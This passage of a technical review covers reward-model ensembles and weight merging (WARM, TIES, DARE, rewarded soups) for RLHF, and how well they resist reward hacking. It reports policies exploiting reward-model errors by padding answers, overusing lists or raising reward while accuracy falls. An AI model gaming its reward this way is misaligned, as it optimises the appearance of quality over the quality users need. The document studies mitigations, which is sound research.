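Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They labelled the data with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the noise in human labels. Most of their reward models had 44 million parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three combinations tested (mean, minimum and variance penalty) improved the final gold score over a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary, and the win rates show a more modest improvement. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the three rules beat those chosen by single models about 58% of the time, with hardly any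 difference between the rules. The mean showed some reward hacking under noise, but the other two did not.

The choice of rule mattered more in PPO training. With noisy labels and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the variance penalty won 63% of comparisons against single models and the mean won 56%. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented reward hacking only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Four or five models seemed to be enough, since adding a fourth helped and adding a fifth mostly did not.

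Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters if reward models start from the same pre-trained model. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two reward models of the largest size scored the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared a pre-trained model and 40% of the time if they didn't.

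This diversity made averaging more effective. The table gives the share of prompts on which the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model. With a single reward model of the same size, the share was 85.3%.

| Five models combined by | Same pre-trained model | Different pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
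| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Using different pre-trained models helped more than any change to the rule for combining scores. On this task, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for the smallest reward models.

Neither team trained its reward models on preferences from different sources, but Wang and colleagues came closer by training one on Anthropic's helpfulness data and another on its harmlessness data. They compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted averages of the raw scores, and counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid sum won more often in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Its lead was largest far from the starting policy, where optimizing the raw average led to reward hacking. Subtracting the reference by itself made no difference, and applying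 the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made the results worse.

### Results since 2025

More recent comparisons have mostly found little benefit from elaborate rules. *BaseReward* tried several weighted combinations and found no clear advantage over the plain mean. Afrin and Shihab had five judges pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using the mean gave a correct answer for 12 problems, using the minimum or the disagreement penalty gave 13 each, and using the best single judge gave 9. The model writing the answers was weak, and only 3% of them were correct, so the test could hardly have distinguished the rules unless one was much better.

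Weights seem to matter when some of the models are poor. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of filling in missing parts of images, got better results after removing a weak reward model from the average, even though this made the ensemble less diverse. When the models are trained on different groups' preferences, though, a small group's model may be weak because it had little data, and removing it also removes that group's preferences.

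### Errors that every model shares

Suppose five reward models all add one point for every 100 words of padding. Their mean and minimum do too. A disagreement penalty doesn't reduce this bonus, because the models agree on it. The log-sigmoid limits how much a long answer can gain, but a longer answer still scores higher.

More generally, write the error of model $j$ as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of each other. Averaging $J$ models gives an error with variance

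$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If each model's error has a variance of 1 and half of that variance is shared by all the models, averaging five models reduces it to 0.6 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and with that correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise looks like an error shared by all four.

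Comparing the models' scores also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If the true quality of an answer were one point lower and every model's error were one point higher, the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error requires evidence other than the scores, such as new human judgments or answers that a program can check.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the quality of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of all the models that the training process could have produced. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Adding models therefore brings the policy closer to the best one available if that average equals the true reward, but closer to a biased policy if the average is biased.

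Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on the mean of five reward models, and about half of its answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the policy trained on people's preferences between summaries. When it trained on factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models in all of these experiments came from different pre-trained models.

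Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic than Coste and colleagues, who found that the cautious rules practically eliminated reward hacking in best-of-N sampling. The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model both to label the data and to judge the results, so any bias it had toward long answers would have counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for the summaries and conversations, and inspected the policies' outputs.

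Mixing model families does not fully solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgment of four language models: the policy itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but the policy's accuracy on math problems improved at first and then fell while its reward kept rising.

Reward models trained on different preference sources should share fewer errors than the members of these ensembles, to the extent that their labellers have different habits. They can still share biases from a common base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even after controlling for the preference data. Two groups' reward models built on the same base could therefore share a preference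 that neither group holds. Score averaging at least allows each source to use a different base model.

A bias shared by labellers across all the datasets, such as a preference for longer answers, has to be corrected in the reward models themselves. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several remedies for length bias, including training data in which the preferred answers are no longer than the rejected ones, and explicit penalties for length. Another method, ODIN, trains a reward model to produce separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score before training the policy. The developer would need to apply a remedy like these to each dataset's reward model before averaging the scores.

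## Averaging the weights of reward models

Weight averaging avoids the main drawback of score averaging because the developer runs one merged network instead of every reward model. However, the models must all have the same architecture and descend from the same pre-trained model. The merged model also returns only one score, so the developer cannot see whether the sources disagree.

### How WARM builds one model

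Ramé and colleagues first fine-tune a pre-trained language model on summaries that the labeller preferred. They turn it into a reward model by adding a scoring layer that converts the network's internal features into a single number. They fit this layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, and start every reward model from the same fitted layer. A randomly initialized layer would produce large errors early in training, and correcting them would distort the features the models share.

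Next they train several copies on the preference comparisons, for 10,000 steps each. The copies must differ, because averaging identical models changes nothing, but not so much that their average stops working. They therefore shuffle the comparisons differently for each run and slightly vary the learning rate and other settings. Some runs also start from different checkpoints, saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of the earlier training on summaries. Much earlier checkpoints would have made the reward models far less accurate.

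The last step averages the $M$ finished models, parameter by parameter:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute, but the result was less accurate. Early checkpoints were worse models, and late ones were too similar to each other for averaging to help.

### Linear mode connectivity

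It isn't obvious that the average of two good networks should be a good network. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so parameters in different layers multiply each other, and the setting halfway between two good ones may be useless. Weight averaging works when the models have a property called linear mode connectivity. By the usual definition, which *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives in a short history of the subject, the loss has to stay low along the straight line between the two models' parameters. Ramé and colleagues use a version for accuracy. For a test set $D$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they require

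$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2,\,D\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1,D)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2,D).$$

If one model gets 75% of comparisons right and the other 71%, their even average must get at least 73%.

They checked this on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from policies that had not contributed to the training data. The inequality held for pairs of models that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. Averaging two models improved accuracy only slightly, since all the accuracies in this test were between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

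Models with different pre-training usually fail the test, and a toy example shows why. Take two reward models with two neurons each:

| | Neuron 1 detects | Neuron 2 detects | Weights on neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Correctness | Padding | +1, −1 |
| Second model | Padding | Correctness | −1, +1 |
| Average of the two | Half of each | Half of each | 0, 0 |

Both models reward correctness and penalise padding, and any given answer gets the same score from each. The network with their averaged weights gives every answer a score of zero. Averaging their scores instead would have worked, because the order of the neurons doesn't affect a model's output.

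Large networks have thousands of neurons that could trade places like this, and nothing makes two separate pre-training runs put the same feature in the same place. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes a severe loss barrier that often appears at the midpoint between independently trained networks. Ramé and colleagues point out that starting from the same random weights is not enough to prevent this. The networks also need to share part of their training.

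The shared part of training can be fairly short. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced a well-known experiment in which several image classifiers train on the same data in the same order up to a chosen point, and then continue separately. Low-loss straight lines connected the finished networks once the shared part was long enough, which took only a small part of the full training. Language models fine-tuned from the same base model share all of their pre-training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that this makes interpolation between them much more plausible than between independently trained networks, but doesn't guarantee that any two fine-tuned checkpoints will merge safely.

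Some methods try to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, which would fix the toy example. They don't work when the two architectures differ, because the parameters have no one-to-one correspondence. In practice, organisations that want to average the weights of their reward models need to agree on a pre-trained model before they start. They have to accept that model's biases and give up the diversity of pre-training that helped score averaging.

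### The 2024 experiments

The WARM reward models were all trained on one dataset, so the experiments test averaging across training runs, not across preference sources. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labeled each pair of summaries after reasoning step by step. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the summary shown first. The reward models were much smaller PaLM models. The gold reward model, a PaLM model somewhat larger than these, got 80.1% of the 92,000 test comparisons right.

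The researchers trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on those comparisons, and averaged the best two, six or ten. They first tested the averages with best-of-N sampling, using up to 1,000 candidate summaries per post. Summaries selected by the six-model average beat randomly selected ones up to 92.5% of the time, with PaLM-L as the judge. No other selection method won more than half of its comparisons against the six-model average.

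After 3,500 steps, a policy trained with the average of six reward models beat the starting model in 99.8% of comparisons. It won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model.

The 79.4% win rate is impressive, but PaLM-L was also the judge here, and the reward models were trained on its labels, so any bias shared by its labels and judgements would have counted as quality. The gold reward model, which was pre-trained separately, also scored the averaged models higher, making it less likely that the improvement came only from the judge's bias.

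Averaging more models delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, as the gold score eventually fell for every policy. Averaging ten models delayed the fall longer than averaging six but didn't raise the peak score, possibly because the last four models were less accurate.

Weight averaging also beat score averaging when both used two models. The researchers didn't test score averaging with more models because of the resources it requires, so it is unclear how averaging the scores of six models would have compared with averaging their weights.

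The two methods differed most clearly when the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced the false labels less often than the score average did. It was slightly worse on the correct training labels, about equal or better on held-out comparisons of the same kind, and better on summaries from other policies. The last advantage was less than one percentage point in the main example plotted, but the pattern still suggests that weight averaging memorises less of what is specific to each run.

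Later papers have used WARM as a baseline, and it has performed fairly well. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), ordinary PPO suffered severe reward hacking and WARM did substantially better, though the paper's own method, PAR, had the highest final win rate. PAR changes the reward model's score after it is produced, so a developer could presumably apply it to a merged model as well. *PIRA* (2025) also reports better results than WARM, but its version of WARM averaged three checkpoints saved at different epochs, which resembles the shortcut that Ramé and colleagues had already found less accurate.

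### Why rare features shrink

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model of a two-layer network to explain the result with swapped labels. The first layer extracts features from an answer, and the second assigns each feature a weight. The features don't overlap, so each can be followed separately.

Let $f_i$ be 1 if model $i$ has learned to extract the feature and 0 if it hasn't. Let $w_i$ be the weight that its second layer puts on the feature, which is also 1 if the model has learned it and 0 otherwise. The feature then contributes $w_i f_i$ to the model's score. If a share $p$ of the $M$ models have learned the feature, the two methods give it these coefficients:

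$$\text{score averaging: }\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i w_i f_i = p, \qquad \text{weight averaging: }\; \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_i\Big) = p^2.$$

If one of five models has learned the feature, $p$ is 0.2. Score averaging gives the feature a coefficient of 0.2, because that model contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. Weight averaging gives it a coefficient of 0.04, because the merged first layer extracts the feature at a fifth of its strength and the merged second layer gives it a fifth of the weight. A feature that all five models have learned keeps a coefficient of 1 under either method. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the coefficient under weight averaging would be $p^L$ in a network with $L$ layers.

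This fits the experiment with swapped labels. To reproduce a swapped label, a run has to learn some accidental detail of that comparison, and different runs learn different details. Those details have a low $p$, so they nearly vanish from the merged model. Almost every run learns the features that predict good summaries, so those features remain after merging.

When the models come from different groups, $p$ becomes the share of groups whose models have learned a criterion. Suppose that one group in five values answers that draw on religious faith, the other four are indifferent to this, and all five value clarity. One answer draws on faith, and another does not but is clearer by 0.1 points. Under score averaging, the faith-based answer gains 0.2 points for drawing on faith, so it wins. Under weight averaging, it gains only 0.04 and loses to the clearer answer, even though nobody in the other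 four groups objected to it. Weight averaging shrinks a sincere criterion in the same way as a memorised labelling error, because both are present in only a few of the models.

Pooling the five groups' data might have avoided this. Each training run would then have included the religious group's comparisons, so all the models could have learned the criterion, though with a smaller weight. The criterion is rare because the groups' models are trained separately.

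A larger coefficient for the minority's model could also compensate. With unequal coefficients, $p$ is the total coefficient of the models that have learned the feature. The religious group's model would need a coefficient of about 0.45 to give its criterion the influence that 0.2 provides under score averaging, since $0.45^2$ is about 0.2. The larger coefficient would also increase the influence of everything else in the model, including its errors.

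The squared coefficient is probably a worst case for two layers, however. The derivation assumes that a model which hasn't learned a feature can't detect it at all, but a large pre-trained model can presumably recognise religious language before anyone trains it on preferences. A small extension of the calculation, which is not in the WARM paper, allows for this. Let the common starting model extract the feature with strength $u$ and give it weight $v$, and let training on the minority's data add $\delta$ to the first and $\epsilon$ to the second. Then

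$$\begin{aligned}
\text{score averaging: } & uv + p\,(u\epsilon + v\delta + \delta\epsilon),\\
\text{weight averaging: } & uv + p\,(u\epsilon + v\delta) + p^2\,\delta\epsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The two differ by $p(1-p)\,\delta\epsilon$, which is zero unless both layers change. If the starting model already detects religious language at full strength ($u=1$) but gives it no weight ($v=0$), the minority's model only has to raise that weight. Both methods then give the criterion a coefficient proportional to $p$, so weight averaging puts the minority at no extra disadvantage. The difference is also tiny when both changes are small, which agrees with Ramé and colleagues' observation that the two methods give nearly the same accuracy when the models stay close together.

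How much a real minority would lose therefore depends on whether its preferences require new features or only different weights on existing ones. Developers can measure this by comparing the accuracy of the weight-averaged model with that of the same models' averaged scores on the minority's held-out comparisons.

### Opposed preferences

The WARM paper doesn't cover groups that want opposite things, but its assumptions extend to them easily. What follows is an inference from those assumptions and not an experimental result. Suppose a share $a$ of the models reward a feature with weight $+1$, a share $b$ penalise it with weight $-1$, and the rest neither extract nor weigh it. Score averaging gives the feature a coefficient of $a-b$. Under weight averaging, the merged first layer extracts it with strength $a+b$ and the merged second layer gives it weight $a-b$, so the coefficient is

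$$(a+b)(a-b).$$

A few cases show how the two methods compare:

| Reward the feature | Penalise it | Ignore it | Score averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Weight averaging shrinks a feature that few models use, whether or not those models agree on its sign. When every model uses the feature, as in the last two rows, the factor $a+b$ is 1 and the methods give the same result. In all cases, the feature gets the sign that most of the models using it give it.

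When two equal camps have opposite preferences, those preferences cancel out under both methods, as in the earlier formality example. The policy's formality then depends on how formal it was at the start and on what else the reward model rewards. A developer who sees only the merged model can't tell this apart from a case in which nobody cares about formality.

### Connectivity between models that disagree

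These calculations assume that the merged network works at all, which the WARM experiments showed only for models trained on the same labels. Merging models trained on different data often works when the data are complementary. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight models, each trained on a different kind of task, such as summarisation or sentiment analysis. Merging worked better with larger models, up to 64 billion parameters, and when the common base model had learned to follow instructions. But these tasks don't conflict with each other.

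The evidence is less encouraging for models that approach the same task differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some classifiers relied on the words the sentences shared and others on their syntax. Classifiers with the same strategy were connected without a barrier, while those with different strategies tended not to be. There might be similar barriers between reward models for groups that judge answers by different criteria, even if the models share the same pre-training.

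*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested connectivity on reward models that score generated images. The interpolated models scored above the straight line between the two endpoints' scores on preference comparisons, but below it on tests of visual understanding, especially at small mixing ratios. Two models can therefore be connected on one test but not on another, so developers would need to check the inequality separately on each source's comparisons.

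Tests of weight averaging with opposed objectives have mostly used policies rather than reward models. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) interpolated between the weights of a model that favours adversarial scenarios and one that favours realistic ones. The mixtures earned more reward than linear interpolation between the two models' rewards would predict. However, both models were trained on combinations of the two rewards, which was meant to keep their weights close enough to interpolate.

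*LEMUR* (2026) reported a worse result from a milder disagreement. Two simulated teachers weighted a running robot's two objectives 60:40 and 40:60. The researchers learned a reward model from each teacher and trained a separate policy on each model. Interpolating between the two policies did not produce an adequate compromise. The policies shared their initial weights but apparently had no pre-training, so this failure may be weak evidence about conflict between fine-tuned language models.

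None of these experiments averages reward models from groups with directly opposed preferences, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of linear mode connectivity in that case. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) makes a similar point about policies. It merges two policies trained at neighbouring trade-offs between objectives to get one in between, but calls this a heuristic because the merged policy isn't guaranteed to behave like one trained for the intermediate trade-off.

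Even if connectivity held, it would promise little to groups in strong conflict. For the earlier sources A and B, with own-scores of 75% and cross-scores of 68%, the inequality would guarantee the even average at least 71.5% on both, which is also the upper limit calculated there for a model that serves both equally. For completely opposed sources, with scores of 75% and 25%, the guarantee drops to 50%, and a coin would satisfy it. (Ramé and colleagues' definition counts ties as correct, so a model that gave every answer the same score would get 100%.)

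Some merging methods deal with opposing changes explicitly. For each parameter, TIES-Merging, one of the four methods that Yadav and colleagues compared, adds up how far the models moved it in each direction. It keeps the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. This reduces interference between models for different tasks. If the models were trained on groups with opposed preferences, the method would discard the change from the side with the smaller total on each parameter.

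### Use in released models

At least two families of released language models have used averaged reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes averaging models, including reward models, from experiments with "various versions of data or hyperparameters". Averaging over versions of the data is closer to merging preference sources than anything in the WARM experiments. But the versions presumably overlapped a lot, and Meta collected the comparisons itself, about 82% of them in general English.

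According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3's reinforcement learning used an improved version of WARM, with weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Other rewards came from running code and from math problems with known answers. The report's description of the training does not specify how many reward models were averaged or whether they were trained on different groups' preferences.

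It is less clear whether Gemma 3's successors use the method. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from a new thinking mode, but its account of instruction tuning doesn't mention weight averaging. Google used several reward models for TranslateGemma, a set of translation models built on Gemma 3. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), one of them was a general reward model that came from an adapted version of the Gemma 3 setup. If that model was a weight average, TranslateGemma combined weight averaging with an ensemble of reward models.

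## Merging for added expertise and choosing the coefficients

Merging is easier to justify when one model has learned a subject that the other hasn't, because no group has to give up a preference. A developer with a good general reward model might want it to recognise correct mathematics too. Collecting comparisons from mathematicians is expensive, but the developer can download a language model already trained on mathematics for free and merge it with the reward model.

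### Adding mathematics to a reward model

In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a mathematics language model, MAmmoTH-7B, directly into a reward model. They had trained the reward model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on a general preference dataset. MAmmoTH-7B also descended from Llama 2, but it had learned to write solutions rather than compare answers.

The two networks differ mainly in the last layer, which predicts the next word in one and returns a score in the other. The researchers averaged the layers before it,

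$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.65\,\theta_{\text{reward}} + 0.35\,\theta_{\text{maths}},$$

and kept the reward model's scoring layer. They also tried a second mathematics model, MetaMath, and a model trained on code. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| | Mathematics | Code | Hard chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
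| General reward model | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 43.5% |
| Merged with the code model | 71.8% | 84.3% | 45.6% | 43.9% |

MAmmoTH raised accuracy on mathematics by 17 points but lowered it on hard chat by about three. On hard chat and safety, the general model already scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little ability to lose there. MetaMath improved accuracy on code slightly more than the code model did, which suggests that part of the benefit came from better general reasoning rather than knowledge of a particular subject.

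Merging also helped with best-of-N sampling in mathematics. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, merging it with MAmmoTH raised the share of correct picks from 35.3% to 40.5%. Merging it with the code model did not improve its picks on coding problems, though few of the available answers were correct.

These gains are large for a method that needs no further training, but they provide little evidence about combining preferences. The general reward model presumably favoured correct answers already but often failed to recognise them. Merging it with MAmmoTH added that missing ability without adding a second group's preferences.

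### Task vectors, trimming and opposite signs

Many merging methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made to a model and not with its full weights. If $\theta_0$ is the shared pre-trained model and $\theta_i$ a fine-tuned one, the task vector is

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0.$$

A weighted average is then $\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$ with coefficients that sum to 1. Averaging two models equally halves both sets of changes. Task arithmetic drops the sum-to-1 requirement, so a developer can add both sets at full strength, which makes sense when the models have learned different things.

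Adding the changes can still cause interference. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found that undoing all but the largest 20% of the changes in a fine-tuned model caused hardly any loss of performance. But in an average, one model's negligible changes dilute another's important ones, and changes in opposite directions cancel.

TIES therefore trims each task vector to its largest changes. Only then does it apply the rule described earlier, averaging the changes in the direction with the larger total and discarding the rest. Here is an example with three parameters, in which each model keeps its two largest changes:

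| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in model A | +6 | +5 | −1 |
| Change in model B | +1 | −3 | +4 |
| Even average | +3.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| A after trimming | +6 | +5 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | −3 | +4 |
| TIES | +6 | +5 | +4 |

On parameter 2, the changes add up to +2, so TIES keeps A's +5 and discards B's −3. The merged model has both of A's important changes at full strength but only one of B's.

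On a set of language tasks, merged versions of T5-large scored 59.6 with plain averaging, 73.5 with task arithmetic and 74.4 with TIES. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so most of the remaining loss came from merging itself.

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced, trims at random. It sets each change $\delta$ to zero with probability $p$ and divides the others by $1-p$, which leaves the expected change the same:

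$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta.$$

With $p = 0.5$, A's changes of +6, +5 and −1 might become +12, 0 and −2. These errors would be drastic in a network with three parameters, but they largely cancel in a large model, where each layer adds up thousands of such terms. The researchers could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect. If two models each lose 90% of their changes at random, only about 1% of parameters keep a change from both, so the models interfere with each other much less.

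DARE works only when the parameter changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning changed most parameters by less than 0.002. DARE stopped working after continued pre-training, which changed them by around 0.03.

Sign clashes between parameters don't reliably indicate disagreement between annotators. Yadav and colleagues found opposite signs even among models trained on the same task. Annotators can also disagree without any sign clash. Suppose one neuron in the base model detects formal language, another detects casual language, and the scoring layer ignores both. A's annotators like formal answers, so training raises the weight on the first neuron to 1. B's annotators like casual answers, so training raises the weight on the second to 1. TIES has no opposite signs to resolve, and the merged model scores formal and casual answers equally.

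When a clash does reflect a disagreement, TIES settles it by the size of the parameter changes. A model that trained for longer may have moved its parameters further, so its source could prevail over one that represents more people. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes rescaling each expert's task vector before the merge to balance their contributions. The developers then dropped some changes at random and erased those that went against the majority direction. Their experts covered mathematics, coding and tool use, so erasing a change could weaken a skill.

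Merging experts in different subjects can fail too. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) reports that directly merging separately trained mathematics and code policies often makes them worse. After the researchers filtered one expert's changes using the structure of the pre-trained weights, the merged models beat the best single expert in both subjects.

### From text to images

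Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, used these methods to build a reward model for answers about images. They merged a text-only reward model with Llama 3.2 Vision, a language model that accepts images. Both were built on the same pre-trained language model. They merged the language layers and kept the image-processing parts of Llama 3.2 Vision and the scoring layer of the reward model.

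The table gives each model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons between answers about images. It also gives how often each model chose a correct answer when picking the best of eight on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

| | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model alone | 42.9% | 46.4% |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% |
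| Weighted average | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| TIES | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7% | 58.8% |

Both original models did worse than chance, and on VL-RewardBench the weighted average was barely better than chance. Task arithmetic did much better, perhaps because it can include one model's changes without shrinking the other's. The merged models did use the images, since without them the best accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 59.7% to 44.5%. On a harder test of university-level questions, however, none of the merged models did much better than chance.

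Neither this paper nor *DogeRM* trained a policy on its merged reward models, so it is unclear how well these models would resist reward hacking.

### Merging policies instead of reward models

*Rewarded soups* (2023), which trains one policy per reward and averages the policies, rests on two hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, measured on every reward instead of accuracy. The second is that the merged policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning no policy from the same training procedure could do better on one reward without doing worse on another.

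If the second hypothesis holds and a user's preferences amount to a weighted sum of the rewards, some mixture of the policies is best for that user. Ramé and colleagues found in an image-captioning test that using the user's weights as the coefficients performed nearly as well as the best mixture. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of preferences, such as those of a user who insists on a minimum level of accuracy and cares only about brevity once an answer meets it.

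Later work found that the hypothesis can fail. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a numerical example, shown here with one parameter $y$ instead of two. The rewards are

$$r_A = -(y-1)^2, \qquad r_B = -4(y+1)^2.$$

A's reward is highest at 1 and B's at −1, so an even merge of the two values gives 0. But B's reward falls four times as steeply away from its peak, so the average reward is highest at −0.6, where it is −1.6, compared with −2.5 at 0.

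One suggestion is to train each policy on a mixture of the rewards. A policy trained on 60% of A's reward and 40% of B's ends up at about −0.45, and one trained on the reverse mixture at about −0.71. Their average is −0.58, almost the best value. In experiments with language models, this gave better trade-offs than *Rewarded soups* between helpfulness and harmlessness and between several qualities of long answers. The only judges were reward models and GPT-4. To do the same with reward models, a developer would have to train each one partly on the other source's comparisons, which isn't possible when organisations can't share their labels.

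*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that merging very different expert policies can produce a policy that does poorly on every objective.

*Rewarded soups* also requires storing every expert. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, instead learn a single merged network with a small adjustable part,

$$\theta(\gamma) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \gamma_k M_k,$$

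where $\gamma_k$ is the user's weight on task $k$ and each $M_k$ is a matrix that takes little space to store. During optimisation they draw new weights at random at every step, so one run covers all users. In an image model the adjustable part added only 0.5% to the number of parameters. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) makes the coefficients depend on the context and the layer as well.

In an idealised case, it makes no difference whether a developer combines the reward models before training or the policies afterwards. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for reward $r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. Multiplying the policies for A and B, each raised to the power of its coefficient, gives

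$$\pi_A^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_B^{\,\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1-\lambda)\,r_A + \lambda\, r_B}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the best policy for the averaged scores.

In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and averaging weights only approximates this product. A policy trained on one reward model may also spend much of its training exploiting that model's errors, while a merged reward model may reward this less from the start. But merged policies need no retraining when the coefficients change.

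### Choosing the coefficients

A model's coefficient sets its share of the merged parameters, but its influence on the scores can be larger or smaller than that share. *UMM-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model with several expert subnetworks and then merges them, warns that a fixed weight in parameter space doesn't guarantee a fixed contribution to the output. If training moved A's parameters five times as far as B's, equal coefficients would leave A's changes five times as large.

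Equal shares are the simplest choice and need no extra data, but the result depends on how the developer divides people into sources. If the developer splits A's labellers into two sources and trains a model on each, their combined share rises from a half to two thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed.

A developer can also set the coefficients in proportion to how much data each source supplied or how many users it represents. Suppose source A supplied 90,000 comparisons on behalf of one million users, and source B supplied 10,000 on behalf of four million. A's coefficient would be 0.9 by data size and 0.2 by population. Data size is a reasonable guide if the sources want the same things, because the model with more data is probably more accurate, but if they want different things, it favours whichever source could afford more labelling. When preferences change over time, the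 developer may also want to give recent data more weight.

When the aim is expertise, searching for the coefficient on a small validation set works well, because choosing one number takes much less data than teaching a model a subject. Lin and colleagues tried coefficients for the added model from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. Larger values made the reward model worse, probably because its scoring layer no longer suited the layers before it. They also tested whether the validation data would have been more useful for training. Fine-tuning the general reward model on a small set of mathematics comparisons raised its accuracy on those comparisons to 90.2%, but its accuracy on RewardBench mathematics rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%.

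The search also takes little compute. Li and colleagues used 400 validation examples, and merging with 11 coefficients took about an hour and a half on ordinary processors. But the best settings varied between benchmarks. Accuracy measured on 400 comparisons has a margin of error of about four percentage points, though differences between coefficients are more reliable than that because every coefficient is tested on the same examples.

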